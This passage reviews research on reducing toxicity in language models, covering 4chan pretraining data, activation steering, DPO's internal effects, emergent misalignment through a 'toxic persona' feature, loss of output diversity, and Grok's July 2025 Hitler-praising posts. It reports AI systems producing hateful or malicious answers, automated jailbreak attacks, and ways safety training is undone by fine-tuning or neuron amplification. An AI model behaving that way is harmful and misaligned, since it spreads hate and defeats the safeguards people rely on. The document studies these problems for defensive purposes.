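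The posts did little harm to the models' general knowledge. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, versions trained on the same number of tokens scored 31.2 percent without 4chan data, 32.8 percent with 20 percent of it and 31.4 percent with 25 percent. These scores are not far above the 25 percent expected from guessing, so the exam could have missed some damage. The models also became steadily better at recognizing toxic text.

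To check whether toxicity had become easier to locate inside the model, the team trained probes on 8,960 texts from ToxiGen, a collection of machine-generated statements about 13 demographic groups. Average probe accuracy was only about one percentage point higher in the model with 25 percent 4chan data than in the model trained without it. But the 4chan model had more attention heads with unusually accurate probes, and inference-time intervention uses those heads.

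The team then steered the models at three strengths (4, 8 and 12) on 3,000 prompts from ToxiGen and 3,000 from Gehman and colleagues' collection. They also tried simply adding an instruction to be respectful and avoid toxic content. Perspective scored the output, here on a scale from 0 to 100. Among the steered models, the one with 10 percent 4chan data was the least toxic:

| Training data | Treatment | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss on web text |
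|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 only | None | 41.40 | 31.15 | 2.60 |
| C4 only | Instruction | 32.12 | 31.00 | 2.62 |
| C4 only | Weak steering | 36.30 | 24.83 | 2.63 |
| C4 only | Medium steering | 28.31 | 20.41 | 2.72 |
| C4 only | Strong steering | 19.82 | 13.33 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | None | 49.50 | 46.08 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan | Instruction | 29.07 | 24.84 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan | Weak steering | 16.25 | 20.09 | 2.65 |
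| 10% 4chan | Medium steering | 8.19 | 14.28 | 2.85 |
| 10% 4chan | Strong steering | 2.63 | 7.11 | 3.23 |

Without treatment, the 4chan model was more toxic, scoring 46.08 on RealToxicityPrompts against 31.15 for the clean model. Weak steering reversed the order, lowering the 4chan model's score to 20.09 and the clean model's only to 24.83. The instruction barely changed the clean model's score on this test, but it lowered the 4chan model's to 24.84 without raising the loss.

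Above 10 percent 4chan data, the steered models became more toxic again, though they stayed less toxic than the steered clean model. The models' ability to detect toxicity kept improving up to 25 percent, so a clearer representation can't be the only factor. One possible reason for the rise in toxicity is that the unsteered model also becomes more toxic as the share of 4chan text grows, which leaves more for the steering to remove.

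### Comparing the models at equal loss

Comparing the two models at the same steering strength favors the 4chan model, because the same strength also degrades it more. Strong steering raised its perplexity from about 14 to 25 (loss from 2.62 to 3.23), while the clean model's perplexity rose only from about 13 to 18.

Comparing the models at roughly equal loss is fairer. With medium steering, the 4chan model had a loss of 2.85, close to the clean model's 2.88 with strong steering. The 4chan model was far less toxic on ToxiGen (8.19 against 19.82) but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.28 against 13.33). Interpolating linearly between the clean model's results with medium and strong steering gives about 14.7 on RealToxicityPrompts at a loss of 2.85, so the two models are practically tied on that benchmark.

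The 4chan model has an advantage on both tests when the steering is weak. At the 4chan model's loss of 2.65, the same kind of estimate gives the clean model a score of about 24 on RealToxicityPrompts, compared with 20.09 for the 4chan model. This comparison is more relevant for a developer who wants to keep the model fluent.

The advantage is probably larger on ToxiGen because the team trained its probes on ToxiGen texts, and because the abuse on a political 4chan board probably resembles ToxiGen's hostile statements about minorities more than the general rudeness in RealToxicityPrompts. The 4chan data may have made hostility toward minorities much easier to remove and other kinds of toxicity only a little easier.

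### Fine-tuning, preference training and attacks

The advantage was not limited to steering. Li and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on general instructions and then used DPO, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. These are the scores on RealToxicityPrompts, with ToxiGen and the loss for DPO:

| Share of 4chan data | Fine-tuning | DPO | DPO, ToxiGen | DPO, loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
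| 0% | 28.00 | 29.67 | 38.86 | 2.71 |
| 5% | 26.21 | 19.85 | 33.91 | 2.70 |
| 10% | 25.78 | 13.02 | 27.45 | 2.73 |
| 15% | 25.81 | 13.19 | 26.88 | 2.74 |
| 20% | 26.39 | 15.97 | 29.34 | 2.75 |

DPO gives stronger evidence for the team's claim than steering does. After DPO, the model trained with 10 percent 4chan data had less than half the clean model's toxicity score on RealToxicityPrompts, and almost the same loss. Fine-tuning alone left the 4chan models only slightly less toxic than the clean model, but they had started out more toxic.

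The experiment also tested an automated attack that searches for strings of characters that make a model comply with harmful requests. Without steering, the attack succeeded on 80 percent of 200 requests for the clean model and 82 percent for the 4chan model. Strong steering reduced these rates to 46 and 38.5 percent. The 15-request difference between the steered models could be due to chance. Strong steering also made the 4chan model much less fluent, which may have made it less able to give a harmful answer.

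### What else the 4chan posts may have changed

4chan posts come from a single forum with its own slang and topics, so they differ from C4's web pages in more than toxicity. The model may therefore have learned to represent "text that sounds like 4chan", which is easier to recognize and avoid than toxicity in general. This would explain why a polite instruction worked so well on the 4chan model.

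The forum's style does not fully explain the results, though. Avoiding that style should bring the model back to about the clean model's level of toxicity, but after DPO it was well below that level. The style could explain this only if the model had also learned to represent the rude passages in C4 as part of that style. A model trained with the same amount of inoffensive forum text would help separate the two explanations, but the team did not train one.

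The experiment also used a small model, Olmo-1B, which has about one billion parameters. A larger model has more dimensions in which to keep features apart, so it might gain less from extra toxic data. The team doesn't recommend 10 percent as a general rule and says developers should find the right share by experiment.

Adding 4chan posts is also different from leaving a web corpus unfiltered, as Meta did. Toxic documents made up 4.3 percent of WebText, so the version with 5 percent 4chan data is the closest to an unfiltered corpus. Its DPO score on RealToxicityPrompts was 19.85, compared with 29.67 for the clean model. This suggests smaller amounts of toxic data may help too, although a model may find it harder to group toxic pages from thousands of sites than posts from one board.

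### Knowledge and tendencies

Filtering has worked much better at keeping models from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) first searched the corpus for a list of technical terms. One version of their filter deleted every document with at least two of these terms, about 8 percent of the pretraining documents. Another version, used for the last part of training, passed those documents to a classifier and deleted only the ones it flagged.

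The filtered models, with 6.9 billion parameters, had much less knowledge of the dangerous topics but did as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated tests. They also resisted relearning the missing material during up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text. Earlier safeguards, added after pretraining, usually failed within a few hundred steps. The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt.

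Maini and colleagues found the opposite for harmful requests. They gave each of their models some training in refusing, fine-tuned it on school mathematics problems, and then measured how often it complied. The mathematics had nothing to do with safety, but such training can undo what a model has learned about refusing. The team varied the pretraining data step by step:

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests the model complied with |
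|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest pages | 43.8% |
| Safest pages plus rewritten unsafe pages | 33.6% |
| The same plus examples of refusals | 25.1% |
| The same plus texts explaining why the requests are harmful | 20.0% |

Deleting the unsafe pages made the model slightly more likely to comply, and every addition made it less likely. All the models had refused nearly everything before the mathematics training, so the filter affected how well their refusals lasted through it.

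O'Brien and colleagues propose an explanation for why their results differ from those of Maini's and Li's teams. A dangerous technique consists of precise facts that appear in few documents, and a model can't work them out if those documents are missing. Toxicity and willingness to help with harmful requests are tendencies that don't require such facts. For example, a model can write a cruel sentence with words it learned from harmless pages. Filtering may therefore remove knowledge durably but not tendencies, and a model may even need examples of bad behavior to learn to avoid it.

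The researchers call this speculation, and some evidence fits it only partly. DeepMind's filtered models were clearly less toxic than the unfiltered one, so filtering affects a model's tendencies, at least until someone prompts or trains it differently. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) reports a similar result for bias in small models trained on a small corpus. Removing the 3.4 percent of sentences that were toxic or hateful reduced bias significantly, and by more than removing the same number of harmless sentences. The team did not test whether the improvement would last after further training.

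The line between knowledge and tendencies is also blurry, because some abuse depends on specific knowledge, such as a rare slur or a coded phrase that only members of a movement understand. The experiments behind the proposal used different models, corpora and attacks. A direct test would remove dangerous facts from one copy of a corpus and abuse from another, then measure how much further training it takes to bring each back.

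### Steering newer models

Steering has improved a good deal since the 4chan experiment, even for models without extra toxic data. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) introduces a method called A-LQR, which borrows from control engineering. A thermostat heats a room according to how far the temperature is from its target, and A-LQR similarly adjusts the strength of steering at every layer:

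correction = (target − v · z) × K × v

v · z measures how strongly the toxicity feature is present in the current state z. If v · z equals the target, the correction is zero. The researchers compute the matrix K in advance, balancing the remaining error against the size of the correction and accounting for how each layer will transform the result. The same set of matrices works for many texts because each layer acts on all of them in a similar, nearly linear way.

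The team tested A-LQR and several other methods five times on 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. ActAdd adds a fixed direction to the hidden state, and Linear-AcT moves the hidden states of toxic text toward the range typical of non-toxic text.

| Model | Method | Toxic continuations | MMLU | Perplexity of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | None | 4.16% | 54.5% | 8.95 |
| | ActAdd | 1.10% | 35.8% | 11.42 |
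| | Inference-time intervention | 0.96% | 50.1% | 10.24 |
| | Linear-AcT | 0.92% | 54.4% | 8.77 |
| | A-LQR | 0.18% | 53.6% | 12.26 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | None | 3.26% | 79.4% | 8.30 |
| | ActAdd | 0.16% | 61.2% | 10.81 |
| | Inference-time intervention | 0.96% | 76.1% | 8.79 |
| | Linear-AcT | 0.78% | 79.0% | 8.94 |
| | A-LQR | 0.12% | 78.5% | 9.01 |

On the Qwen model, ActAdd and A-LQR reduced toxicity by almost the same amount, but ActAdd lowered the MMLU score by 18 points and A-LQR by less than one. Perplexity rose by about 30 percent with ActAdd and 9 percent with A-LQR. Crude methods such as ActAdd might have done less damage with gentler settings, because the researchers chose every method's settings for low toxicity and high diversity without looking at MMLU or perplexity.

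On Gemma, A-LQR raised perplexity by more than a third, whereas Linear-AcT cut toxicity by more than three quarters with no visible side effects. But Linear-AcT barely worked on the largest Qwen model in the study, which has 32 billion parameters. It reduced the share of toxic continuations only from 3.72 to 3.14 percent, while A-LQR reduced it to 0.22 percent with MMLU and perplexity almost unchanged. The researchers did not vary the training data, so it is unclear whether adding 4chan posts would help a method like A-LQR, but there is little toxicity left to remove on these prompts.

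Another way to improve steering is to choose the attention heads differently. A head can contain information about toxicity without having much effect on what the model writes, so an accurate probe does not guarantee that shifting the head will help. *CausalDetox* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) selects heads by estimating whether each one is both necessary and sufficient for toxic output. On prompts based on ToxiGen, this lowered the average toxicity score of Llama 3 8B from 0.250 to 0.183, compared with 0.208 for heads selected by probe accuracy. Two human annotators found the same order, but they rated at most 60 texts per method, and the gap between untreated and treated output was about three texts.

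Their tests also show that steering can suddenly make a model's output much worse. With 10 selected heads and a strength of 5, Mistral-7B had a toxicity score of 0.306 and a perplexity of 9.4. With 18 heads at the same strength, toxicity fell to 0.046, but perplexity rose to 71.8 and GPT-4o-mini's fluency rating fell from 1.82 to 0.30.

A single direction may also be too coarse because toxicity takes many forms, and the direction away from a racist stereotype may differ from the direction away from a crude joke. *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) describes a method that allows for such differences. The method cut toxicity by up to 43 percent more than Linear-AcT, with the largest gains on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3 8B.

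### Steering only when needed

Most text is harmless, and steering it brings no benefit but can still do damage. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, therefore add a gate that sets the strength separately for each token. A small classifier at each layer estimates the probability h that the current state belongs to toxic text, and the method mixes the original and the steered state accordingly:

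new state = (1 − h) × original state + h × steered state

The token gets a fraction h of the shift, so it gets 5 percent when h is 0.05 and 95 percent when h is 0.95. In the experiments, the classifiers needed only 32 toxic and 32 harmless sentences, and they add almost no computation.

The team illustrated the difference without offensive text by steering a model away from bananas. Ordinary steering also changed text unrelated to fruit. Given the start of a fairy tale about an old man in a forest, the steered model switched to writing about computer code. With the gate, it continued the story, even at twice the steering strength.

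For toxicity, the researchers allowed each method to raise perplexity on Wikipedia by at most 5 percent and lower MMLU by at most 3 percent, and reported the lowest toxicity it could reach within those limits. The test used a different set of provocative prompts, so the figures are much higher than in the previous table:

| Model | No steering | Inference-time intervention | The same with a gate |
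|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 25.5% | 16.5% | 11.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 18.5% | 7.0% | 3.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 29.4% | 18.8% | 13.8% |

The gate helped because it left Wikipedia text and exam questions almost untouched, so the researchers could steer toxic text harder before reaching the limits. It did not always beat simpler ways of deciding when to steer. CAST, an older method that switches steering fully on or off, reached 11.1 percent on the larger Qwen model, but only 14.1 percent on Gemma. The gate worked better on the Qwen models when combined with a method that adds one fixed direction, which brought the larger model down to 9.8 percent.

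*GAPS* (Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues, 2026) also chooses which individual numbers in the hidden state to change. It leaves out those that carry no reliable information about toxicity. For each of the rest, it models the values in toxic text and in non-toxic text as two bell curves, and changes the number only if its current value fits the toxic curve better. For example, if a number averages 2 in toxic text and 0 in non-toxic text, with the same spread, the method changes it only when it is above 1.

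On Gemma 3 4B, this lowered the share of toxic continuations from 6.52 to 0.48 percent, compared with 3.52 percent using only the gate from Ferrando de las Morenas's team. On Qwen3 1.7B, it lowered the share from 6.42 to 2.32 percent, compared with 4.06 percent using only that gate. The limits on perplexity and MMLU were the same as before, and the best Gemma result came very close to the MMLU limit. Fereidouni and colleagues picked the best result from a range of strengths for each method, so a developer who has to set the strength in advance may get somewhat worse results.

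Both teams measured the side effects of steering mainly on harmless text, where a good gate does almost nothing. Their limits on these effects are therefore little guide to the quality of the text that the gate changes, which could include a victim's account of abuse or a history of a massacre. In the banana experiment, a prompt about a monkey that eats 20 bananas a day activated the gate. One version of the steered model continued with a sentence about cheese, and another wrote that the monkey "lives in the file".

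## Preference training: what it changes inside a model

Steering has to run every time a model generates text. Post-training instead changes the model's parameters so that it generates inoffensive text by default. Preference training, a common form of post-training, uses pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. It can more than halve a model's toxicity, but it leaves most of what the model learned from the web in place and often makes the model's answers more similar to each other.

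### From an add-on to a default

A method for steering can also become a method for training. Meng, Mehrabi and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute Controlled Fine-tuning for Large Language Models*, train a small auxiliary model that steers the main model's next-token probabilities in much the same way as FUDGE. Instead of drawing text from the steered distribution, they fine-tune the main model to move toward it:

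loss = ordinary training loss + λ × KL(model ‖ steered distribution)

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, as in PPLM, and λ sets its weight. The steered distribution changes as the model does, so the team keeps updating it during training. After training, the model no longer needs the auxiliary model.

Meng and colleagues argue that deleting toxic texts from the fine-tuning data is less reliable. Fine-tuning only on clean text doesn't train a model to handle toxic prompts, so it may still answer them offensively. Their model gave fewer inappropriate responses and detected toxic text about as well as a model with ordinary fine-tuning.

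### Learning from preferences

Preference training needs only a judgment about which of two answers is better. In its original form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), it has three steps:

1. Developers fine-tune a base model on examples of good answers.
2. The model writes two answers to each prompt, and people choose the one they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score r that predicts these choices.
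3. An algorithm adjusts the first model to write answers with high scores, minus a penalty for moving away from the model of step 1.

The usual assumption about people's choices is

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

If A has a score of 2 and B a score of 0, people should choose A 88 percent of the time. The penalty in step 3 is β times the KL divergence from the step 1 model, which is called the reference model. The best possible solution is then

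P_new(answer) = P_ref(answer) × e^(r(answer)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. As in controlled generation, this multiplies the original probability by a factor for the wanted attribute. If r is the logarithm of P(non-toxic), the factor is P(non-toxic)^(1/β), so 1/β does the job of GeDi's exponent. Here, however, the factor applies to complete answers. An ideally trained model would begin fewer sentences with words that tend to lead to an insult, which GeDi and DExperts can't do reliably.

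Nobody can compute Z, which is a sum over every possible answer. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way around it. Solving the formula for r gives

r(answer) = β log [P_new(answer) / P_ref(answer)] + β log Z

Both answers to a prompt share the same Z, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. The model's own probabilities can therefore replace the reward model, and ordinary training can replace reinforcement learning. The loss for direct preference optimization (DPO) is

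loss = −log σ( β log [P(y₊)/P_ref(y₊)] − β log [P(y₋)/P_ref(y₋)] )

- y₊ is the preferred answer and y₋ the rejected one.
- P is an answer's probability under the model in training, and P_ref its probability under a frozen copy of the reference model.
- The first logarithm measures how much more likely training has made the preferred answer, and the second does the same for the rejected one.
- β sets how far the model has to move from the reference to satisfy a given preference.
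- σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the difference into a probability that people would prefer y₊. The closer this is to 1, the lower the loss.

At the start the two models are identical, so both logarithms are 0, σ(0) is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one. With β = 1, the difference between the logarithms is ln 4, or 1.39, which gives a σ of 0.8 and a loss of 0.22. With β = 0.1, reaching the same loss would require the ratio between the two probabilities to change by a factor of 4¹⁰, about a million. For answers of 20 tokens, that averages a factor of two per token.

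Pairs that the model ranks wrongly have the most influence on training. A pair's weight is 0.5 at the start and falls to 0.2 when its σ reaches 0.8. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting, the model's output could degenerate.

### The toxic vectors in GPT-2

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, examined GPT-2 Medium before and after DPO. The model has 24 layers, each with 4,096 neurons in its feedforward part. For each token, the model keeps an internal state x, a list of 1,024 numbers, and each neuron adds this to it:

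GELU(x · k) × v

The vectors k and v are fixed parameters, unlike the stored keys and values that PPLM changes. GELU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns negative ones into small negative numbers or zero. So k determines when a neuron is active, and v determines what it adds. If v points in a similar direction to a word's vector, the active neuron makes that word more likely.

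To find the neurons that promote toxicity, the team trained a linear probe on Jigsaw's 561,808 labeled comments. The probe told toxic from non-toxic comments with 94 percent accuracy. They then selected the 128 neurons whose v was most similar to the probe's direction. Several of these promoted swearwords, and others promoted words such as "hypocritical" and "arrogant", or "disgrace" and "coward". Subtracting just one of these neurons' v vectors from the model's final state lowered the toxicity of its output by a third.

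For the preference pairs, the team used Wikipedia sentences as prompts. GPT-2's most likely continuation was the preferred answer, and a continuation that PPLM had steered toward toxicity was the rejected one. This produced 24,576 pairs without any human judgments, and training needed only about 6,000 of them. Perspective scored the results on the 1,199 most provocative prompts from Gehman and colleagues' collection:

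| Treatment | Average toxicity | Perplexity on Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.453 | 21.70 |
| Subtracting one neuron's vector | 0.305 | 23.30 |
| Subtracting the probe's direction | 0.245 | 23.56 |
| DPO | 0.208 | 23.34 |
| DPO, then amplifying seven neurons | 0.458 | 23.30 |

DPO more than halved toxicity but barely changed the parameters. Every part of the model, including the toxic vectors, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its earlier version (1 means the same direction). The toxic neurons became less active because small changes in earlier layers added up to a shift in x, which moved it out of the region where x · k is positive for these neurons.

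Most of this shift came from thousands of neurons that are normally inactive. Their activations are slightly negative, and DPO had moved their v vectors slightly in the direction opposite to the shift. Multiplying that change by a negative activation reverses its direction, so each neuron added a small amount to the shift. Lee and colleagues suspect that the change is spread so thinly because DPO penalizes moving away from the reference model.

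The researchers multiplied the k vectors of seven toxic neurons by ten. Toxicity returned to its original level and perplexity did not rise, which shows that the model could still easily be made to produce toxic text. The result doesn't prove that DPO had worked mainly by suppressing those neurons, because amplifying them could also restore toxicity that DPO had removed in some other way.

### How much the toxic neurons explain

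Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, tested whether quieting the toxic neurons explains DPO's effect. In the untreated model, they set only those neurons' activations to their average values after DPO. If the explanation were right, this should have lowered toxicity about as much as DPO did. They used the same prompts as Lee's team but scored the output with Detoxify, so the two sets of scores aren't comparable.

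| Model | Untreated | DPO | 256 toxic neurons changed | Share of DPO's effect | All four groups changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 24% | 0.139 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 3% | 0.278 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 2% | 0.260 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 16% | 0.138 |

The toxic neurons account for about a quarter of the effect in GPT-2 and almost none of it in Llama and Gemma. Yang and colleagues found that DPO changes nearly all neurons a little. A neuron's contribution to toxicity is its activation times the alignment of its v with the probe. If the alignment is +0.5, lowering the activation from 0.4 to 0.3 cuts the contribution from 0.20 to 0.15. If the alignment is −0.5, raising the activation from −0.2 to −0.1 cuts the contribution from 0.10 to 0.05. The table sorts neurons into four groups by the signs of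 their alignment and activation. Lee's team had considered only neurons for which both are positive.

Changing all four groups together lowered toxicity about as much as DPO, or more. But the groups contain every neuron whose contribution fell, which is more than half of the total, and leaving out the neurons whose contribution rose should make the result look better. The evidence for these four groups as a mechanism is weaker than the evidence against the simpler explanation. When the team represented toxicity by three directions instead of one, they also found that many neurons pushed toward it along one direction and away from it along another.

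The dispute does not affect Lee and colleagues' broader finding that DPO suppressed the toxic behavior rather than removing it. In all four models, the neurons' v vectors were almost the same after training. But developers may not be able to remove the behavior by deleting a small number of neurons.

### Later training and the "toxic persona"

A change this thin is easy to reverse. Lee and colleagues cite work in which as few as 100 fine-tuning examples undid a model's safety training, and Maini's team found that even school mathematics could weaken a model's refusals. (A deployed model's default can also change without any training, as when new instructions altered the behavior of xAI's chatbot Grok in July 2025.)

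Fine-tuning a model on bad answers to one kind of question can also change how it answers unrelated questions. Earlier researchers had found that OpenAI's GPT-4o gave malicious answers to unrelated questions after fine-tuning on insecure code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) investigated this at OpenAI in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 wrong answers about a single subject, such as health, law or car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Models with no safety training changed in much the same way.

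The team used a sparse autoencoder to find out what had changed inside the model. This is a second network that breaks a model's internal state into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They searched 2.1 million features for those that had become more active after the bad training. They named the feature that most strongly influenced the malicious answers "toxic persona". In WebText, GPT-2's training corpus, the passages that activated it most were usually toxic speech by morally dubious characters.

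Strengthening this feature made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models give fewer of them. The team explains this by proposing that a model learns many characters from its pretraining text, including nasty ones. Making such a character more active is an easy way to raise the probability of wrong answers about cars, but it also changes the model's answers on other subjects.

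The feature can serve as an early warning because it became more active when only 5 percent of the fine-tuning answers were bad, while the test for malicious answers still detected none. The damage was also easy to repair. After fine-tuning on insecure code, 35 steps of training on secure code, with four examples per step, cut malicious answers to 0.1 percent, and training on correct health advice cut them to 0.5 percent. Wang and colleagues caution that such retraining may not work for other kinds of bad behavior.

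In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four models with public weights. Strengthening a single feature in a well-behaved model made as many as 62 percent of its answers malicious. The team searched a million web documents for the likely sources of these features and found many stories about villains and domination. A toxicity filter would probably miss some of these stories.

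### Less varied answers

Preference training can turn people's slight preference for one output into a model's strong tendency to produce it. Suppose a model produces two good jokes equally often, and 55 percent of people prefer the first. That corresponds to a difference in reward of 0.2. With β = 0.1, the optimal solution multiplies the odds of the first joke by e², or 7.4, so the model now produces that joke 88 percent of the time. With β = 0.05, the share rises to 98 percent.

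According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), annotators tend to favor answers to which a base model already assigns high probability, even when the alternatives are equally correct, so even a reward model that predicts their choices perfectly will favor conventional text.

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, were the first to measure the loss of variety systematically. They trained a Llama model with 7 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts and sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 posts. After RLHF, the summaries of a post were much more alike in wording and meaning than after supervised fine-tuning alone, though they contradicted each other about as often. Summaries of different posts were also slightly more alike. A stronger penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned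 model reduced variety further, although the team had expected it to preserve variety. RLHF produced better summaries, and first experiments on general instructions showed no clear loss of variety.

Later work suggests that the training data matter at least as much as the method. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed three versions of Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish every stage of training. The Think version learned from the written reasoning of two other models, and the Instruct version from a broader mix of sources. RL-Zero went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The table shows how each stage changed the average difference in meaning between answers to the same prompt, in percentage points of the base model's value:

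| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

DPO removed much more variety from Instruct than from Think, which had little left before DPO. Instruct's fine-tuning started from the fine-tuned Think model and restored some of the lost variety, probably because Instruct's fine-tuning data were broader.

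Some of this loss of diversity is harmless, since a model that stops making mistakes also gives fewer different answers. When the team compared only correct answers, 38 percent of the loss remained on one programming test, but 83 percent remained on a test of following instructions. Stories also became more alike in meaning, although a judge model preferred them to the base model's more than 97 percent of the time. Their wording became more varied, so a measure like distinct-n could have shown an increase in diversity. None of this training aimed specifically at toxicity, so these figures don't show how much detoxification alone would reduce diversity.

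### Do all models give the same answers?

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 70 models on open-ended requests and measured similarity by comparing numerical representations of the answers. In 79 percent of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Different models also gave similar answers, and most of their metaphors about time compared it to a river.

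In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that these numbers lack a proper baseline. Jiang's team reported the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, which is naturally very low, and described it as only a reference for the scale. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, and between 20 and 32 percent of these pairs also exceeded a similarity of 0.8. Jiang's pairs did so two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains. When Schaeffer and colleagues sampled newer models, 80.5 percent of the metaphors about time still involved a river. Neither team collected human answers for comparison, so it is unclear how much more repetitive the models are than people.

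### Restoring variety

The simplest way to get more varied answers is to ask for them. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably increased their measures of variety. A method called Verbalized Sampling, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes, asks the model for several answers with a probability for each, then picks one at random. The probabilities may be unnecessary. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the method with a plain request for many answers. With 100 answers from GPT-4o, the original Verbalized Sampling prompt covered 77.6 percent of the possibilities and the best plain prompt covered 92.8 percent. Most of that gap came from Verbalized Sampling's placement of the request in the system prompt, since a plain request placed there covered only 76.3 percent.

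Other methods change the training. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) lists several, including DivPO, which keeps good but rare answers when selecting training data. Changing the training may be necessary when a model can no longer do what a prompt asks.

Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, trained models to favor one side of a cultural disagreement, such as individualism over collectivism, and then instructed them to answer from the other side. The favored side quickly became the default. With more training, the models became worse at taking the other side on request, whether the method was supervised fine-tuning, RLHF or DPO. In most failures, they could no longer identify which answer matched the requested view, and they rarely refused outright.

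The team did not test toxicity, but a model with an inoffensive default could in principle lose its ability to write a convincing villain in the same way. Training the model further, only to recognize which answer expressed which view, restored much of the lost ability and mostly preserved the default. For questions where the default should vary, Dierking and colleagues propose that developers set how often each view should appear and train the model for high reward while keeping to those frequencies.

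## Grok in July 2025: a default changed by an instruction

Like further training, a few sentences of instructions can undo a model's inoffensive default. In July 2025, Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Adolf Hitler in public replies to users of Musk's social network X. xAI blamed its own instructions in the chatbot's system prompt, the text that an operator places before every conversation and that users usually don't see.

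### Two changes to the instructions

xAI changed Grok's instructions over the July 4 weekend and again late on July 7. The first change was public because xAI posts the system prompt on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) quotes a new line telling Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided they were well substantiated. Another line told it to assume that subjective viewpoints in the media are biased.

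xAI disclosed the second change in its July 12 apology, which is quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. xAI said that an update to the code behind the bot had accidentally restored instructions the company had stopped using. They told Grok that it was not afraid to offend politically correct people, and that it should reflect the tone and language of the post it was answering and keep its replies engaging. xAI concluded that these instructions had led Grok to continue the hate speech it found in a thread when it should have refused.

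| Instruction | Added | Removed |
|---|---|---|
| Make "politically incorrect" claims if they are well substantiated | July 4 weekend | Evening of July 8 |
| Match the tone of the post, and don't fear giving offense | About 11 p.m. Pacific time, July 7 | About 3 p.m., July 8 |

During the 16 hours when both were in effect, a user asked Grok which 20th-century figure would be best suited to deal with supposed hatred of white people. Grok named Hitler, as PinkNews' *Musk’s AI firm forced to delete chatbot posts after Grok rebrands itself* (2025) reported. Grok also called itself "MechaHitler", the name of a villain in a 1992 video game, and described people with Jewish surnames as radical activists.

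xAI deleted many of the posts and limited Grok to replying with images. It also announced that it would now block hate speech before Grok posted it, which suggests that it had no effective output filter before. DeepMind's researchers had shown four years earlier how much such a filter can do, even with a model trained on unfiltered text.

### Which instruction was to blame

xAI's explanation is plausible but incomplete. The company reported testing individual lines to find the ones responsible, but it published no results, and it removed both sets of instructions on the same day. The timing of the Hitler posts fits the second change. However, TechCrunch had already reported on July 6, in *'Improved' Grok criticizes Democrats and Hollywood's 'Jewish executives'*, that Grok was telling users that Jewish executives dominate the film studios and influence their politics. The first change may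 therefore have shifted Grok's default before the second made it much worse.

xAI also stated that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model", a phrase that appears in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). This is true in the sense that nobody had retrained the model. But an instruction can only bring out text that a model is already able to write, and how easily it does so depends on training. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, names Grok's training and the material it draws on as likely contributors. Musk himself wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", and a few days later he complained about the political slant of the text on the internet. Both remarks are about the model at least as much as about the instructions.

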